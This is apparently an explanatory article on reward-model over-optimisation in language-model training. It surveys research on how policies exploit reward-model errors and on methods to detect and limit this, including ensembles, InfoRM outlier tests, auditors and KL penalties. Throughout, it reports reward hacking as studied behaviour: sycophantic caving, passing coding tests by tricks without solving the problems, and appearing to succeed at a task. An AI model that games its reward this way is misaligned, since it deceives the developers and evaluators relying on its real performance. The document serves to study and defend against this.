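The usual accuracy test would barely detect this error, because only 0.2% of random pairs include a bad answer. Reading the highest-scoring answers works much better. Of 10,000 answers to one question, about ten would be bad, and they would fill the top places. Reading the top 20 would almost certainly reveal all the bad answers, while 20 random answers would have a 2% chance of including any.

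### How far optimisation moves the responses

The last column of the table gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Selection makes some answers more probable than they were under the starting model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability changes, averaged over the answers the assistant sends.

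For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could have produced it. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Among winning answers, log u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm of the multiplier is

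log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that no two answers tie. With n = 100, an answer at the very top becomes 100 times as probable, which is why a bad share of 0.1% grows to nearly 10%.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this movement does to true quality. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the judges. Its labels on pairs of responses trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimised policies against a small model and used the large one to measure the real result. They set the starting model's score to 0 and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. The large model's score then followed

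- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model and the method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under the first formula, the true score returns to its starting level at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL divergence. If the true score peaked at n = 100 answers per question, the whole gain would be lost at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

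Noise in the scores causes some of the shortfall. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. Such noise shrinks the gains but never turns them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length.

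Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model of any size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same effect, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

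*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

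When true performance starts to fall depends on the reward model's error. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tracked reward and true performance on three tasks. With length bias, performance peaked early and then declined. With sycophancy, it rose with the reward for a long time before the two diverged. On coding problems, it dropped abruptly below its starting level once the policy found ways to pass tests without solving the problem. A developer who expects performance to change smoothly may therefore measure it too rarely.

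### New responses and wrongly scored ones

A policy is supposed to produce responses that the starting model seldom produced, so newness alone doesn't indicate a reward-model error. Suppose that during training the shelter's assistant begins to add a poison helpline number to its answers about grapes. These new answers deserve their high scores, but answers that recommend the home remedy don't, and they may be equally new. Familiar answers can also get scores they don't deserve. For example, the judges compared many answers that confidently gave the wrong opening time, and often missed the mistake.

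A method that treats every new response as an error would block the helpline number and miss the wrong opening time. Separating new responses from wrongly scored ones requires information about quality that is not in the reward model's score. Fresh human labels provide it directly. Failure searches and trained auditors provide it only to the extent that their own labels are right. Ensemble disagreement and distance from familiar responses do not provide it, so they can only indicate which responses to check.

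### A check kept out of the optimisation

Developers can keep a second reward model and never train the policy on its scores. At regular intervals, they score the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts with both models. If the first model's average score keeps rising while the second's falls, they stop training and return to an earlier version of the policy.

The large model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was a perfect check because the researchers had defined quality as its score. In practice, a second model is less reliable. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may have strongly correlated errors, in which case both models' average scores would rise together on bad responses. Training the second model on different judges' comparisons and building it on a different base model should reduce the number of errors they share. Developers also weaken the check each time they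 use it to choose between versions of the policy, because they are selecting for high scores on the second model as well.

Fresh human labels avoid the errors that models share, and optimisation makes them more efficient at finding errors. In the earlier example, a reviewer who reads 50 answers selected by best-of-100 has a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, compared with 5% for 50 answers from the starting model. Reviewers should therefore keep reading the current policy's answers as the policy changes.

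Developers can also use the new labels to retrain the reward model and then continue optimising the policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a retrained reward model, adds βd log k to the final true score. In effect, each round starts again on the early, rising part of the curve. They assume, but did not test, that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up. In their calculation, retraining does not reduce the loss from noise.

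People can make the same mistakes as the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier project in which human feedback trained a robotic hand to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More labels from people watching the same video would not have corrected this. So the shelter's reviewers need to see the facts, such as a list of opening hours, as well as the answers.

### Ensembles with a pessimistic score

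Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. Coste and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. One of their rules takes the lowest score, and another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. The table applies both rules to three answers, multiplying the variance by 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
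|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Bad, and all three overrate it | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

A plain average would still choose the second answer over the sound one, while both pessimistic rules reject it. None of the rules rejects the third answer. The scores also need a common scale before they are combined. Preference pairs don't determine the zero point for each prompt, so a model may give the lowest score only because it has the lowest offset.

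In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) indirectly compare a single standard reward model with an ensemble that uses its members' lowest score. They trained policies based on Llama 2 7B with several reward models and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with those from their own method, InfoRM. On prompts that test helpfulness, InfoRM won 58.5% and lost 13.9% of comparisons with the single model, and won 44.0% and lost 17.7% against the ensemble. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won 63.6% and lost 7.6% against the single model, and won 49.1% and lost 16.3% against the ensemble. The ensemble therefore did better against InfoRM than the single model did on both kinds of prompt, though it still lost more often than it won.

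The difficulty in the third row of the table persists. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members share errors. Beigi and colleagues say that a method that compares two reward models to find errors is weak for the same reason, since both models had learned from the same data and had the same biases.

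Pessimism can also lower the scores of sound answers. If the three models disagree about the new helpline number because their training included no such numbers, its score falls along with that of the home remedy.

### Outliers inside the reward model

InfoRM changes what the reward model represents and then looks for unusual responses in that representation. It first compresses the reward model's thousands of features to a short list, usually 128 or 256 numbers, and training penalises any information in the list that does not help to predict the judges' preferences. The test for reward hacking has four steps:

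1. Collect responses from the starting model and from the current policy, and compute the short list for each.
2. Find the mean and covariance of the starting model's lists, and use them to calculate each policy response's squared Mahalanobis distance.
3. Convert that distance into a p-value, the chance that a response from the starting model would be at least as far away. If the lists follow a normal distribution, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, whose values are known.
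4. Count the share of policy responses with a p-value below a limit such as 0.01. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

When each response is represented by a list of 128 numbers, the squared distance of the starting model's responses averages 128, and 1% of them exceed about 168. A policy response at 140 is unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.2, while one at 200 has a p-value below 0.0001. If training changed nothing, about 1% of policy responses would exceed 168. The lists are not exactly normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues filter the starting model's responses to bring them closer to a normal distribution.

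When the researchers trained policies against a standard reward model, the outlier share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training at the rise produced better responses than either completing it or training with a penalty on distance from the starting model. The researchers checked the link between outliers and bad responses with four language models and 15 datasets, and it held only in InfoRM's compressed representation. Among a standard reward model's features, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to bad responses. Developers therefore need to train an InfoRM model to use the test, even if they use the model only as a monitor.

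The compression may remove some harmless novelty, because an unfamiliar layout that doesn't affect the judges' preferences should barely change the 128 numbers. But like other distance scores, the test can still flag an unusually good answer and miss a familiar mistake, such as the wrong opening time.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of errors. GPT-4 labelled responses as bad using three criteria: severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. A reader can spot all three without checking facts. A fluent, relevant but false answer about grapes would not have counted as bad, so the experiments do not show that it would have been an outlier.

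### Searching for failures before training

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for errors before anyone optimises a policy. They count a response as a failure only if it clearly belongs to the preferred or the rejected class and the reward model's score contradicts that class. The helpline answer is new, but it would not count as a failure because its high score is correct.

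Suppose the right answer about grapes scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1. The reward model fails if it gives a reworded right answer −1.5, below the wrong answer, or a reworded wrong answer 1.5, above the right one. The method finds such cases by generating variants of known good and bad responses, using the reward model's own scores to guide the search. This doesn't require guessing in advance whether length, tone or something else causes the errors.

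Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to two collections of safety-related preferences, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. They searched for variants of only the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, which tend to influence its learning most. They added the variants that reversed the ranking to the training data, with the correct labels, and retrained the model. They then altered test responses by adding needless words, or by repeating, capitalising or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less in the retrained models than in normally trained ones. Accuracy on unaltered responses stayed about the same, as did the quality of policies trained on the new scores.

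However, each variant's correct label is assumed from the model that generated it. A variant counts as good if the model was trained to give preferred responses, and as bad if it was trained on reversed preferences. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether variants belonged to the intended class, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers add human labels.

The method was also strongest on the less dangerous kind of error. It was clearly better than the alternatives at finding good responses with low scores, but only about as good at finding bad responses with high scores. Optimisation makes a policy miss some good responses that score low, but it steers the policy towards bad responses that score high.

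### Auditors trained on the reward model's features

Beigi and colleagues train a detector, which they call an auditor, while a language model keeps searching for responses that score highly and that the auditor accepts. The auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's final features as input and estimates the probability that a response deserves its score. It keeps learning from the language model's responses, including older ones that it had missed. The reward model stays fixed.

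The auditor needs examples of both classes. The good examples are responses that human judges preferred and that also passed a check specific to the task. The search produces the bad examples, but some high-scoring responses that it finds may be sound, so Beigi and colleagues rank them by

(1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the found response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response scores 1, the rejected one −1 and the found one 4, G is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the found one, in feature space, matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. With G at 1.5, a C of 0.9 gives a rank of 0.15, and a C of 0.2 gives a rank of 1.2, which makes the response a likely bad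 example.

This rule could misclassify a new kind of good answer as bad. The helpline answer, for example, may be better than the rejected answer in a way that the preferred answer was not. Beigi and colleagues tested for this with good responses that had a low C and bad responses that had a high C. The auditor's average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it had learned more than the rule that helped to label its examples.

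In another test, the researchers compared 500 good and 500 bad responses, all with high rewards.

| Method | Average for good responses | Average for bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's features evidently contain a difference that its score does not reflect. But the good responses came from the preference data, so the auditor may succeed partly by recognising where a response came from. The reported accuracy also varies with the test. The auditor's error rates for high-reward responses were between 4.4% and 8.6%, which would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on every task, above the average of 0.82 in the other evaluation.

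During policy training, Beigi and colleagues multiply the reward by the auditor's probability raised to a power, usually 2. With a power of 2, a probability of 0.89 leaves 79% of the reward, and one of 0.21 leaves 4%. This works only for positive rewards. At a probability of 0.21, a bad response's score of −2 would rise to −0.09, so developers have to fix a zero point first.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the policy gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. "Gamed tests" is the share of coding answers that pass tests by a trick.

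| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gamed tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a distance penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model retrained on the failures found | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
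| With the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use failures from the same search, so the difference between them suggests that a running auditor gives some benefit beyond a single round of retraining. All the results come from the team that designed the auditor. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed tests almost five times as often as the starting model.

An auditor works best on the kinds of error it has seen. Auditors trained on sycophancy could detect length bias, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from gamed tests was weaker, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62. Errors in the preference data are even harder to detect. If the judges preferred confident but wrong opening times, the auditor's good examples may include them unless the separate check catches the mistake. Developers also need access to the reward model's features, which an outside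 supplier may not provide. The auditor also stays fixed while the policy trains, so the combined reward has errors of its own that the policy could learn to exploit if it is optimised for long enough.

### Staying close to the starting model

Most developers also subtract from the reward a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. They can do this without knowing what might go wrong, and keeping the divergence very small guarantees a low limit on how often the policy produces bad responses. If 0.1% of the starting model's responses are bad, a policy with a divergence of 0.01 nats can produce at most about 0.8% bad responses, however highly the reward model scores them.

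The guarantee weakens quickly with distance. At a distance of 0.34, the bad share can reach 9.5%, the same as with best-of-100, which moves the responses more than ten times as far. Best-of-100 changes the probability of every kind of answer, whereas a policy could move the full 0.34 just by giving the home remedy more often. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that a well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while moving it only a small distance.

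In their experiments, a penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given distance, the true score was the same with or without it, but the small reward model's score was higher with the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The penalty also restrains good changes. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, it reduced sycophancy by 13.8 percentage points and helpfulness by 9.1. Miao and colleagues compared it with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's representation, which lets the policy change its wording as long as the representation's 128 numbers stay in their usual range. With the same reward model under both penalties, GPT-4 preferred the responses trained with the Mahalanobis penalty in 57.0% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and those trained with the ordinary penalty in 13.0%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30.0% and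 24.2%, so the ordinary penalty held the policy back more on helpfulness prompts, where the policy had more to learn.

Neither penalty corrects faults that the starting model already has. Beigi and colleagues' starting model gave up correct answers 34.1% of the time, and a policy that never moved away from it would do so just as often.
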